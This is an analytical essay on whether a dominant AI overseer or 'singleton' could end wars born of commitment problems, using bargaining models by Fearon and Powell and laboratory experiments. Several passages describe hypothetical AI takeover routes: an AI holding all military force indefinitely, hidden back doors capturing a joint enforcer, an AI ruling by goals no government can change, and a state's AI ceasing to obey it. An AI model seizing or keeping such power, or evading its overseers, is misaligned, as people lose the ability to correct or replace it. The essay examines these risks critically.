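# Would a single dominant AI overseer remove the commitment problems that lead to war?

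## The claim that one supreme authority would end war between rivals

States sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Political scientists attribute many of these wars to a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a bargain to fighting, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. An old remedy is a supreme authority with enough force to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose giving that role to an AI overseer, a hypothetical system that would hold more force than any state and use it to enforce rules among them.

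The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which its author calls speculative, makes a bold version of the claim. It credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a ruling one. The essay predicts that competition for control of the future may stop. This could happen if one actor outgrows all the others, because growth and power shifts (changes in what each side could win by fighting) could become very fast once AI can do most of the intellectual work that people do. If no actor does, and the outcome stays uncertain, rivals would have reason to let their AIs negotiate a settlement. Each would give up its weapons in exchange for the best share it could get, and AI would enforce the deal.

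On both routes, an AI singleton, as the essay calls it, ends up controlling all military force. It could keep control indefinitely because it neither dies nor faces outside rivals. According to the essay, people underrate the negotiated route because states have never behaved that way.

### Hobbes, Waltz and Bostrom

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the same reasoning in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that where no common power stands over two people, whoever performs his half of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. His answer was a sovereign strong enough to make breaking a promise worse for people than keeping it. People could agree among themselves to submit to a sovereign, or a conqueror could force them to. *Freeing Thucydides* describes the same two routes. But Hobbes did not propose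 a sovereign over states. He compared kings to gladiators, permanently armed and watching each other, yet thought their subjects could live and work tolerably well behind the frontiers.

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism, centred his explanation of war on anarchy, by which he meant the absence of any government above states, not necessarily disorder. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* summarises his view that without an external authority, no state can be sure that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy", and that the spread of democracy does not change this. Waltz expected war to persist as long as there was no world government, and E-International Relations notes that he considered such a government highly unlikely.

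Waltz agreed with Hobbes about what keeps the peace, but he did not want a world government. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he warned that the prospect of one would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". A central agency is of no use to states unless it can protect them from each other. It needs more power the more dangerous they are to each other, and that power gives every state more reason to fight for control of it. Waltz therefore thought that building such an agency among great powers could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

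The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that spreads until everyone finds it in their interest to follow it. A machine singleton might guarantee security and leave everything else alone, so that it was almost invisible in daily life.

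According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. This makes part of the claim true almost by definition. If an authority can stop every challenge to its rule, rivals beneath it cannot fight a major war unless it lets them. It is less clear whether any real authority would fit the definition, how it would come about, and what it would do with its position. Bostrom acknowledged that people under a bad singleton would have nowhere to go and nobody to intervene, whereas other states can overtake a bad state or intervene in it, and its people can leave.

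### Why rivals fight when a bargain would serve them better

Suppose a baker could teach an assistant all her recipes. The shop would earn more, and both would gain. But once he knew the recipes, the assistant could open his own shop across the street and take half the customers. He promises not to, and he may mean it, but both know the promise will do little to stop him once he has the recipes. So the baker dismisses him before he learns them, and both end up poorer, even though neither is mistaken about anything. This is a commitment problem, and a court could solve it by holding the assistant to a contract.

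Among states, the rising power is in the assistant's position. It may sincerely offer to respect its neighbour's interests for ever, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise in twenty years, when it will be stronger. The declining neighbour may then prefer a preventive war, one started by a side that expects to be weaker later. A slow shift in power leaves the two states room to adjust, and the political scientist Robert Powell worked out formally how large a shift must be to make peace impossible.

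Now suppose the two are only haggling over wages, and the assistant says another bakery has offered him more. He would say so whether or not it was true. If the baker doesn't believe him and the offer is real, she loses a good worker whom she would gladly have paid more. This is an information problem. States have it too, because they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that rational states would both prefer to a costly and risky fight. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and the inability to commit.

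In a security dilemma, one side's precautions alarm the other, which responds with precautions of its own. Suppose a baker's assistant, worried about his job, starts copying down customers' telephone numbers. The baker finds the list and begins interviewing replacements, which convinces the assistant that he was right to worry, and he copies faster. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard treatment in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In his account, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nehme, in *World Politics*, reports that neorealists and most of their neoliberal critics trace security dilemmas to the lack of a common sovereign.

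These problems often occur together, but they have different solutions. Full disclosure would solve the information problem, but it would not help the baker, who already knows exactly what her assistant could do and when. The security dilemma can lead two states to arm even if neither wants anything the other has, whereas a commitment problem arises only when there is something to divide.

An enforcer, meaning any third party or device that makes breaking an agreement impossible or not worthwhile, acts directly on the commitment problem. It can also ease the security dilemma if states trust its protection enough to stop arming. Force alone does not reveal private information, so *Freeing Thucydides* also requires the enforcer to be able to receive such information from each side, check it, and keep it safe. If the enforcer's force is overwhelming, states have much less reason to bluff about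 military strength, because they won't be able to fight. They would still bluff about how badly they want something, which would presumably lead to poor deals and deadlock instead of war.

### The argument for an AI overseer

Put in order, with the steps that the essay leaves implicit filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is almost always a settlement that both prefer to fighting.
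2. Rivals fight anyway because they cannot trust each other to keep the settlement, or because each hides what the other would need to know to find it.
3. An enforcer that detects and punishes every breach makes promises credible. Inside a country, the state already does this for private contracts.
4. Great powers have never had such an enforcer, because no global institution has earned enough trust for them to hand it their weapons.
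5. An AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules and go on following them, which no human institution can offer.
6. Rivals need not trust the AI completely. They need only expect more from the deal than from an early war or from falling hopelessly behind.
7. Rivals who can agree at all would rather settle the matter permanently than leave the balance of force open to later challenge, so the enforcer, once in place, stays.

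The early steps of the argument are ordinary bargaining theory. Most of the difficulty lies in the new claim, that an AI could give guarantees that people cannot. For such a guarantee to work, the AI must follow its rules, and every government involved must be able to satisfy itself that the AI will do so, even when the rules go against the government whose engineers know it best.

The proposed precedents are the American states, which handed military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union, which gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. Neither is a very close match. Eleven American states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861, which led to the bloodiest war in the country's history, and the European Union's members kept their armies. The American case does show that states can create an enforcer over themselves without conquest.

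Incompatible goals would not seriously threaten a negotiated settlement. Two sides that want the same indivisible prize could agree on a lottery weighted by their strength, and both would do better than by fighting for it. The exception is a pair of enemies who each value the other's losses for their own sake. Destruction is then no longer a loss for both sides, so they have nothing to bargain over. Governments might also forbid their AIs to bargain, but leaders could then bargain directly or use other AIs.

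Verification is harder, because inspecting an AI system does not by itself show how it will behave, and one side could subtly sabotage a system the two build together. The author replies that AIs could examine one another far more thoroughly than human negotiators can, and that an agreement needs only enough verification, not perfect verification. That is a fair point about agreements in general, but how much is enough depends on what a party loses if it turns out to be wrong, and a state that has permanently given up its weapons could lose everything.

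*Freeing Thucydides* is more optimistic about trust in AI than most governments would be today. It predicts that by the time leaders have to decide whether to accept an AI overseer, armies and economies will already run largely on AI, and the systems leaders rely on every day will explain to them why a deal is better than the alternative. This would make leaders more likely to accept, but it would not make accepting wise, since they would be taking advice on whether to hand over power from the kind of system that would receive it.

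Rising stakes could lead rivals to negotiate or to fight. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but expects higher stakes to push rivals towards negotiation, with the strongest pressure on the others when one actor nears a decisive lead. Small agreements might then quickly grow into comprehensive ones. One reader objected that rising stakes could instead end in war, because the fear of not being the winner becomes intolerable. The essay has no full answer to this objection. It offers only a tentative guess that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct the deals, and allows that building trust might take so long that somebody wins first.

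### Five questions about any supreme authority

The argument describes what an ideal enforcer would do. Whether a real one, human or artificial, would do the same depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the authority detect and punish breaches? An enforcer that learns of a secret weapons programme too late, or cannot stop it at a bearable cost, leaves the original problem where it was.
2. Do the rivals believe it is impartial? A state that expects the verdict always to favour its enemy will go on arming, even if the authority is in fact perfectly fair.
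3. What holds the authority to its own promises? Hobbes accepted that nothing does: his sovereign is not a party to the covenant that creates it, and so cannot break it. For states asked to disarm, this only moves the commitment problem up a level.
4. Who controls the authority and its successors? One of the parties might take it over, openly or in secret, which amounts to capture. An AI might not die, but engineers will repair it and replace it with newer versions, and each replacement is a chance to change whom it serves.
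5. Can rivals create the authority without fighting first? Handing over weapons is itself a power shift, and a very large one. Whoever disarms early is exposed until the enforcer works.

Waltz's warning concerns the last two questions, and a military writer has since applied a similar worry to AI. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a journal of the US Marine Corps University, Zweibelson (2023) suggests that an AI singleton could bring a world free of war, but could also set off a catastrophic war between those who have a working singleton and those still trying to build one. Bostrom likewise counted among the main risks an attempt to create a singleton by force against opponents with significant power. He also noted that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be dangerous.

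### Who would be in charge

People who talk about AI ending war between states may mean any of three different arrangements, all of which can be called a "singleton".

One state might become dominant through AI, with its government still in command and the AI as its instrument, like a navy or an air force. Such a state would be a hegemon, much stronger than any rival. It might also hold what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its preferred outcomes on everyone else and keep doing so. It could police disputes between weaker countries, but no one could enforce the promises it made to them. They would have to trust its government, which an election or a coup could replace.

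An AI enforcer created by agreement would not take orders from any single government. The rivals would write its rules together and give it the force needed to apply them. This arrangement addresses the commitment problem most directly, but it also requires the most cooperation before the enforcer exists. The parties' agreement would not make the arrangement just. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that the settlement serves whoever holds power when it is made. If the AIs are loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves, dispossess everyone else, and make the result permanent.

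An AI might also rule in pursuit of goals that no government set or can change. Such a ruler might well stop wars between states, if only because they interfered with its goals. But if it treated states badly, they would have no agreement to appeal to and no way to replace it.

These arrangements can turn into one another. If one signatory has a hidden back door into a joint enforcer, that signatory is in effect the hegemon. A dominant state whose AI stops obeying it loses its independence, as do all other states.

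## A bargaining model with and without an enforcer

How good an enforcer has to be depends on what the rivals could get by fighting. Suppose two states share an oilfield that yields a benefit worth 1 every year, for ever. They can divide the benefit however they like, or fight one war for all of it. The winner keeps the whole field, but the war permanently destroys a share *d* = 0.2 of its yield. State 1's probability of winning, *p*, is 0.5 this year and 0.8 from next year on, so the power shift *D* is 0.3. Both states know this. The set-up follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*, but the numbers are illustrative.

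### The bargaining range

If the states fight this year, state 1 has a 50% chance of winning a field that will then yield 0.8, so it expects *p*(1 − *d*) = 0.4 a year. State 2 expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is also 0.4. Each would rather have anything above 0.4 in peace than go to war, so both prefer any division that gives state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Those divisions make up the bargaining range. It is always *d* wide, because peace saves exactly what war would destroy. Next year the same sums come out differently:

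| | This year (*p* = 0.5) | From next year (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 expects from war | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| State 2 expects from war | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Shares for state 1 that both prefer to war | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 0.84 |

Each year, there is a range of divisions that both states prefer to war, but the two years' ranges do not overlap. Any fixed division that state 2 prefers to war this year gives state 1 less than 0.6. Next year state 1 can expect 0.64 by fighting, so it will want to reopen the deal.

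### Why the declining state attacks

State 2 can foresee this. If it attacks now, it expects 0.4 a year. If it waits, state 1 might let it have the entire benefit this year, but from next year state 1 will take no less than 0.64, leaving state 2 at most 0.36. If state 2 is patient, meaning it values next year's benefit almost as much as this year's, one good year doesn't make up for the smaller share in every later year, so it attacks.

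In symbols, a patient state 2 prefers war if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*).

The left side is what it expects from fighting now, and the right side is the most it can keep after the shift. The terms in *p* cancel, which leaves Powell's condition:

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The power shift adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to what state 1 can expect to win by fighting, which is more than the 0.2 that peace saves the two states together. If state 1's chance of winning had risen only to 0.7, or if war had destroyed a quarter of the benefit, the states could have stayed at peace. With these numbers, state 2 attacks only if it is patient enough to value next year's benefit at more than about 94% of this year's.

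The war is wasteful because a permanent equal split would give each state 0.5 instead of 0.4, but state 1 cannot commit itself to one. Fearon explains that the declining state, here state 2, attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. In his example, German leaders in 1914 feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Austria could not have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

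Powell's calculation favors state 2, the declining state, because it makes all the offers and gives state 1 just enough to keep it from attacking. In Fearon's version, the rising state sets the terms. After the shift, it would take 0.84 and leave state 2 with 0.16, so state 2 would have even more reason to fight now. If the states were very patient, any foreseen shift in power would be enough to cause war in this version. When Powell's condition is met, war follows even if the declining state has the bargaining advantage.

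### One condition for three kinds of commitment problem

The same reasoning works without an oilfield. Let *M*₁(*t*) be the total that side 1 can guarantee itself from time *t* onwards, for example by fighting, and let *M*₂(*t*) be the same for side 2. *B* is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is the value today of one unit of benefit next period. The most that side 1 can credibly offer is everything there is this period, plus whatever it will not be able to take for itself later, which is worth δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)] today. If that comes to less than *M*₂(*t*), side 2 fights. Rearranged, this is Powell's general inefficiency condition:

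δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

In words, bargaining fails when one side's power grows more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting, so the condition never holds if power never shifts. For the two patient states, in yearly averages, state 1's power grows by 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24, while peace would save 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. In the equivalent version in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004), what state 2 can seize now and what state 1 can seize next year add up to 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.04, which is more than the 1 available. The article proves that if every peaceful path reaches such a point, no pair of strategies that both sides would stick to can avoid the waste.

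Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, rewrites the condition to show that, for a given shift and surplus, war is more likely the weaker the rising state is at the outset. If state 1's chance of winning rose from 0.2 to 0.5, state 2 would attack whenever it valued next year's benefit at more than 90% of this year's. The effect of initial strength disappears when states are very patient.

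Fearon described three commitment problems that seemed distinct. The first, preventive war, is the oilfield case. The second arises when whoever strikes first has an advantage. Suppose power never changes and the states are evenly matched, but the attacker wins 65% of the time. Each state then expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from striking first, and the claims again add up to 1.04. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, here 0.15, no stable division exists when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. Powell recognized that this problem also involves a power shift. A state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its own chance of winning drops from 65% to 35%.

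Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out but cannot turn their backs on each other without an effective sheriff. He doubts that pure cases are common, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

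The third problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that if each concession changes the odds only slightly, the weaker side gives way bit by bit and never fights. War requires a jump in the odds, such as one caused by losing a mountain pass. If the state demanding land also dictates the terms, any jump can lead patient states to war. If the state giving up land dictates them, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 0.25 with the numbers used here.

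Weapons are also a source of power, so this result bears on rivals who disarm in favour of an enforcer. If they disarmed in small, matched steps, each side's odds of winning a war against the other would stay roughly the same, but those odds would jump if one side completed a large step before the other.

Powell argues that disputes over something indivisible, such as a throne, are commitment problems too. The rivals could settle them by lottery, but the loser could still go to war. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing party cannot then go to court.

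### Adding an enforcer

Fearon writes that the rising state may be unable to bind itself without "some third party capable of guaranteeing agreements". Neither his article nor Powell's works out how strong or how honest that third party would have to be. The calculations below extend their model and are not their results.

Suppose the two states agree on an equal split, backed by an enforcer. From next year, state 1 could get 0.64 by breaking the agreement, a gain of 0.14 a year. To deter this, the expected penalty must be larger than the gain. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance that the enforcer detects the breach and acts, so an enforcer that punishes only half of all breaches needs a punishment worth more than 0.28 a year. If state 1 could dictate terms after the shift and take 0.84, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.34 a year.

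A less equal agreement is easier to enforce. If state 1 gets just under 0.6 from the start, state 2 is still slightly better off than in a war, and state 1 gains little more than 0.04 by breaking the agreement. The enforcer has to make up only the 0.04 by which the power shift (0.24) exceeds the surplus from peace (0.20). When a shift is just large enough to cause war, a fairly weak enforcer could therefore prevent it, without being militarily stronger than everyone else.

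State 2 also doesn't need to be sure that the enforcer will work, as long as state 2 keeps its own army. If the enforcer fails, state 2 still gets the 0.36 it would have had anyway. It prefers the equal split to an immediate attack if it thinks the enforcer has at least a 29% chance of working. If state 1 would dictate terms after a failure, that minimum rises to 71%.

An enforcer may also take some of the benefit for itself. Let *t* be the share that the states expect it to take, whether as an open tax or through later abuse of its position. The states then have 1 − *t* to divide, and each needs at least 0.4 to prefer the arrangement to war. Together they need at least 0.8, so *t* can be no more than 0.2. The limit is *d*, the share that war would destroy, whatever the balance of power, because the two war payoffs always add up to 1 − *d*.

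Capture is harder to tolerate. Suppose the states disarm, and state 2 suspects that the enforcer secretly serves state 1. State 2 gets nothing if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. If it puts the probability of capture at 20%, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as from war, and at any higher probability it would rather fight. The possibility that the enforcer secretly serves state 2 instead does not offset this risk, because state 2 would know if it had arranged that.

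The more the enforcer takes for itself, the less risk each side can tolerate that it serves the other. If it takes 10% of the benefit, each side can tolerate only about an 11% chance of this. States would accept a worse enforcer if war were more destructive. In Powell's version, however, no power shift between states that start out equal can cause a war that destroys more than a third of the benefit. Where such a shift does lead them to fight, they will not accept an enforcer that they expect to take more than a third. The one-third limit disappears if the rising state dictates the terms, since even a very destructive war can then be better for the declining state than waiting.

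Once the states have disarmed, nothing in the model keeps *t* below *d*. The enforcer can promise to keep *t* low, but its promise is no more credible than state 1's was. Rulers have long had the same problem with their own followers. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models leaders who compete for power and are tempted not to pay what they owe to past supporters. In this model, an absolute leader, whom no third party can judge, can credibly recruit only limited support.

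An enforcer that is still gaining strength is itself a rising power. Suppose its chance of defeating everyone else will rise from 0 to 1 in a single year. The shift then adds 0.8 to what it can take, which is more than the surplus of 0.2, so patient states would rather destroy it while they can. This assumes that the enforcer wants the benefit for itself. An enforcer that wanted only to apply its rules would be no threat, but the states would have to believe that before it became too strong to stop. People may also be less calculating than the states in this model, so laboratory experiments by the political scientist Kai Quek and others are relevant.

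### Commitment problems under a government

Powell's 2004 article collects cases in which people who already live under a government still face commitment problems, so anarchy can't be the only cause. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs and a rich elite would gain from a coup only when the economy is doing badly. The poor would promise years of low taxes to prevent one, but once the economy recovers and the threat passes, they would no longer have a reason to keep taxes low. The rich foresee this and launch the coup during the slump.

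Civil wars over secession can follow the same course. In one of Fearon's models, a temporarily weak government offers rebels control of their region. The rebels expect the government to recover soon and take the region back, so they fight while it is weak. In both cases the highest authority in the country is a party to the dispute, so nobody can make it keep its word. Powell shows that a faction in power may also choose a foreign war that leaves its country worse off, if victory would improve its chances of staying in office and its domestic rivals cannot promise it an equally good share in peacetime.

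A defender of the supreme authority could reply that governments which suffer coups and rebellions are too weak to count as one. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* lends this some support, since it associates violent cases with states that lack an effective monopoly on force. But the strongest statistical evidence for his mechanism comes from American state governments, which have such a monopoly. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo found that parties that expected to lose control of a state legislature tended to protect their policies from their successors. They did so through nonviolent measures that made government clumsier, such as giving the governor a line-item veto over the budget.

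Powell argues that when democratic governments pass up worthwhile investments, the cause is their inability to commit, a problem that any form of government can have. A world authority with a real monopoly on force might therefore suppress wars between states and still be unable to make binding promises to them. Its ability to make such promises would depend largely on whether its subjects could ever again threaten it.

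### What enforcement leaves untouched

The oilfield states go to war because one state's chance of winning rises by 30 percentage points within a year. Powell suspected that economic growth shifts military power too slowly for this to happen often. A sudden lead in AI might shift it quickly enough. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states cannot foresee power shifts exactly and must estimate them from past and present strength. Commitment problems still cause war in that model, but less often than in models where states know about power shifts in advance.

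Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power result from states' decisions to arm. If state 2 can see state 1's decision to build new weapons, it can threaten to attack before they are ready. The threat deters state 1, and there is neither a power shift nor a war. If state 1 can build in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapons before state 2 finds out. State 2 knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. When states choose whether to arm, then, preventive war requires uncertainty as well as the inability to commit.

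An honest inspector might do more good in that situation than a heavily armed enforcer. If the inspector reliably reported every secret programme, the threatened state could use force itself, and no supreme authority would be needed. This works only if the threatened state can still stop the programme when the report arrives.

Private information can also cause war without a power shift. Suppose state 1's chance of winning is fixed at either 0.5 (weak) or 0.8 (strong). Only state 1 knows which, state 2 thinks both equally likely, and state 2 makes a single final offer. State 1 always accepts an offer of 0.64, which leaves state 2 with 0.36. State 1 accepts an offer of 0.40 only if it is weak, which leaves state 2 with 0.60. If state 1 is strong, it rejects the low offer and fights, and state 2 expects 0.16 from the war. The low offer therefore brings state 2 an average of 0.38, so state 2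 makes it, and half the time the result is war. State 2 can't solve this by asking state 1 how strong it is, because a weak state 1 would claim to be strong. An enforcer of agreements can't help here because there is no agreement to enforce.

Fearon finds this pattern in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and a good plan. But the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing the plan could have ruined it.

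The ability to commit can matter less when a country has private information. Debs compares bargaining in which the country making the offers can bind itself to future terms with bargaining in which it cannot. Power does not shift in this model, but the country receiving the offers has private information about its strength or resolve. Without binding promises, that country demands more at the start because it expects harsher terms later if it shows weakness. Debs concludes that the inability to commit is not a compelling explanation for war in this setting. The danger comes from a strong country's hope of defeating its opponent in one decisive battle, after which it would never have to concede anything again. An enforcer would have to forbid the attack, because making promises binding would not be enough to prevent it.

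Powell argues that uncertainty may explain why many wars start but is less likely to explain why some go on for decades. About a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and he finds it hard to believe that the two sides still misjudge each other after so long. He also points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If he is right, an enforcer would help most in conflicts where the sides already know each other well.

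The model has so far assumed that weapons cost nothing. Powell describes a separate mechanism, in which states fight to escape the burden of staying armed. Suppose the two states split the benefit equally and each must spend 0.12 a year to deter the other. Each has 0.38 left, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from a war, because the winner would no longer need an army. Even if arming for a surprise attack brings no advantage, at least one of two patient states prefers war once their combined military spending exceeds *d*. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

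An enforcer could remove this cause of war only if the states trusted it enough to disarm. If they kept their armies as insurance against the enforcer, they would pay for both.

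## Laboratory experiments on enforcement

Experimenters can have people bargain for money under different rules. This is a small-scale version of something nobody can do in practice, which is to rerun an international crisis with and without an enforcer.

### A computer that holds a demand fixed

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had 70 Harvard students bargain in pairs over a prize of 10 points. In each pair, one student led a rising country and the other a declining one. The rising player demanded a share of the prize, and the declining player either agreed or went to war. If the declining player agreed, the rising player confirmed the demand in a second stage, and the declining player could again agree or fight. A war split the prize 5–5 in the first stage and 7–3 in the rising player's favour in the second. Each side lost 2 points if they fought in either stage.

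With enforcement, the computer held the rising player's first demand fixed. Without it, the rising player could ask for more in the second stage. A declining player who fought at once got 5 − 2 = 3 points, but one who waited could get only 3 − 2 = 1 by fighting later. A rising player who was free to revise the demand could therefore take 9 points and leave 1, so in theory war is certain. If the demand is fixed, the rising player should ask for 7 from the start and the declining player should accept the remaining 3, avoiding war.

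War occurred in 59% of outcomes without enforcement and in 20% with it. Halfway through, the students switched from one rule to the other. Among pairs who knew each other's costs, war rose from 33% to 67% where the computer stopped holding demands fixed, and fell from 56% to 11% where it started, according to Quek's supplementary materials. Each of those four percentages is based on only about nine pairs, but war moved in the same directions among pairs who did not know each other's costs.

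No state has ever had an enforcer like this computer. It cost nothing and had no interests of its own, and both players knew the rule before they began. In the oilfield model's terms, it stopped every breach, took no share of the benefit and could not secretly serve one side. The experiment therefore isolates how much fighting the commitment problem causes and how much of that fighting a perfect enforcer would prevent. It does not test how good a real enforcer would have to be.

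A fifth of outcomes were still wars, apparently in large part because of greedy demands. In the first three rounds, between 67% and 100% of the failures under enforcement followed offers of exactly 3 points, which the declining player could get from war anyway. That player lost nothing by refusing, but the rising player lost 4 points. The students swapped roles at random, so they could learn from both sides that such offers were risky. In rounds 11 to 15, the declining player could also attack before hearing any demand. Quek's estimates for those rounds imply war in about 73% of cases without enforcement and 8% with it. Even a perfect enforcer can only hold people to a bargain they have accepted, and they may reject one that gives them no more than war would.

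Some of the students knew only that their opponent's cost of war lay between 0 and 4 points. Quek found that they did not fight significantly more or less often than students who knew the exact cost. This is limited evidence against the information problem. Without enforcement, theory predicts certain war whether or not the players know each other's costs, so private information could not raise the predicted rate of war. With enforcement, a rising player who is unsure of the opponent's cost does best on average by demanding 6 or 7 points. The opponent's actual cost was 2, so the opponent had no reason to fight over either demand.

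### Binding promises and low offers

Binding promises prevented fewer wars in a larger experiment in China. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, recruited 470 students in Nanjing for several versions of a two-stage game, with 10 tokens to divide in each stage. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens, and the declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

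Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player had only 10 to give in the first stage and could break any promise about the second. Theory predicts an immediate attack every time, and declining players attacked in 56.6% of rounds. The other versions changed one feature each:

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Immediate attacks | Immediate attacks after a first offer of all 10 tokens |
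|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift (from 70% to 30%) | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding promises | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same opponent in every round | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |

Making the promise binding reduced attacks by 12 percentage points, compared with a 39-point reduction in war in Quek's experiment. Low offers again explain part of the remaining conflict. A declining player needed 11 tokens over the two stages to do as well as by fighting, and rising players offered less than that in 42% of cases. Declining players attacked after 60% of those low offers, but also after 32% of offers that were high enough.

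The rule made the rising players' promises credible, but those players gained nothing from it. They earned 3.6 tokens a round with binding promises and 3.7 without, while the declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. In theory, the rising side should have received the whole benefit of avoiding war. A rising state that expected an outcome like the one in the laboratory would have little reason to help create an enforcer.

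In the baseline, declining players attacked after 69% of first offers below 9 tokens but only 47% of offers of 10. In theory, the size of the offer should have made no difference, because even 10 tokens is less than a declining player can expect from war. Accepting 10 was nearly as good as fighting on average and much safer, since war brought either a gain of 15 or a loss of 5. It was also an equal split of the 20 tokens. Abbink and colleagues suggest that caution or a sense of fairness could explain the pattern. A rising power can apparently make war less likely with a large concession now, even if nobody can hold it to anything later.

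The cost of fighting made a larger difference than binding promises. When war cost each side 9 tokens, attacks nearly disappeared in the later rounds. When it cost 1 token, attacks were common and a generous first offer hardly reduced them. This fits the bargaining model, in which peace is worth more when war would destroy more. Abbink and colleagues point out the awkward implication that the easiest way for states to raise the cost of war is to build more destructive weapons. An enforcer that reliably punished attackers would also raise it.

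Letting players chat reduced attacks to 29%, although nothing they wrote was binding. The rising players' stated plans for the second stage still had little effect. Players seem to have used the chat to agree on an equal split, either 10 tokens at once or 5 in each stage. Talking may therefore be enough to prevent some of the wars that theory attributes to the commitment problem, at least when the gain from cheating is small.

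### Enforcers who can take bribes

In both war experiments, the enforcer was a rule in a computer program. A human enforcer has temptations, which economists study with a public goods game. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a version in which ten people get $10 each. The experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each goes home with $30, but if one person puts in nothing while the rest put in everything, that person goes home with $37.

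In rich Western countries, players typically contribute about half their money at first, then less and less. Contributions recover if players can pay to punish each other. But most players would rather let someone else do the punishing, and those who are punished sometimes take revenge. Giving one player the job of punishing, paid for by taxes on the others, deals with both problems. Leaders with more power can sustain more cooperation, which is close to what Hobbes would have expected.

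In 2017, Muthukrishna and three colleagues tested what happens if the leader can also take bribes. They had 274 people in Canada play in groups of four to seven. Players could keep their points, contribute them to the pool or offer them to the leader. The leader could punish each player, accept the player's offer or do nothing. Contributions were 25% lower than in the same game without bribery, a difference of 1.4 points a round out of an endowment of 10. This implies a fall from roughly 5.6 points to 4.2.

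Strong leaders were about twice as likely as weak leaders to accept bribes. When the pool paid a poor return, strong leaders raised contributions if players couldn't bribe them but lowered contributions if players could. Muthukrishna and colleagues had predicted this, because a bribe from every player is worth more to a leader than one share of the pool. Leaders therefore gain more by punishing people who don't pay bribes than by punishing people who don't contribute.

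In the games with a poor return, showing players everything the leader did, including taking bribes, recovered nearly all of the lost contributions under strong leaders but none under weak ones. When players saw only how much the leader had contributed, they contributed slightly less under weak leaders, who set a bad example by contributing little.

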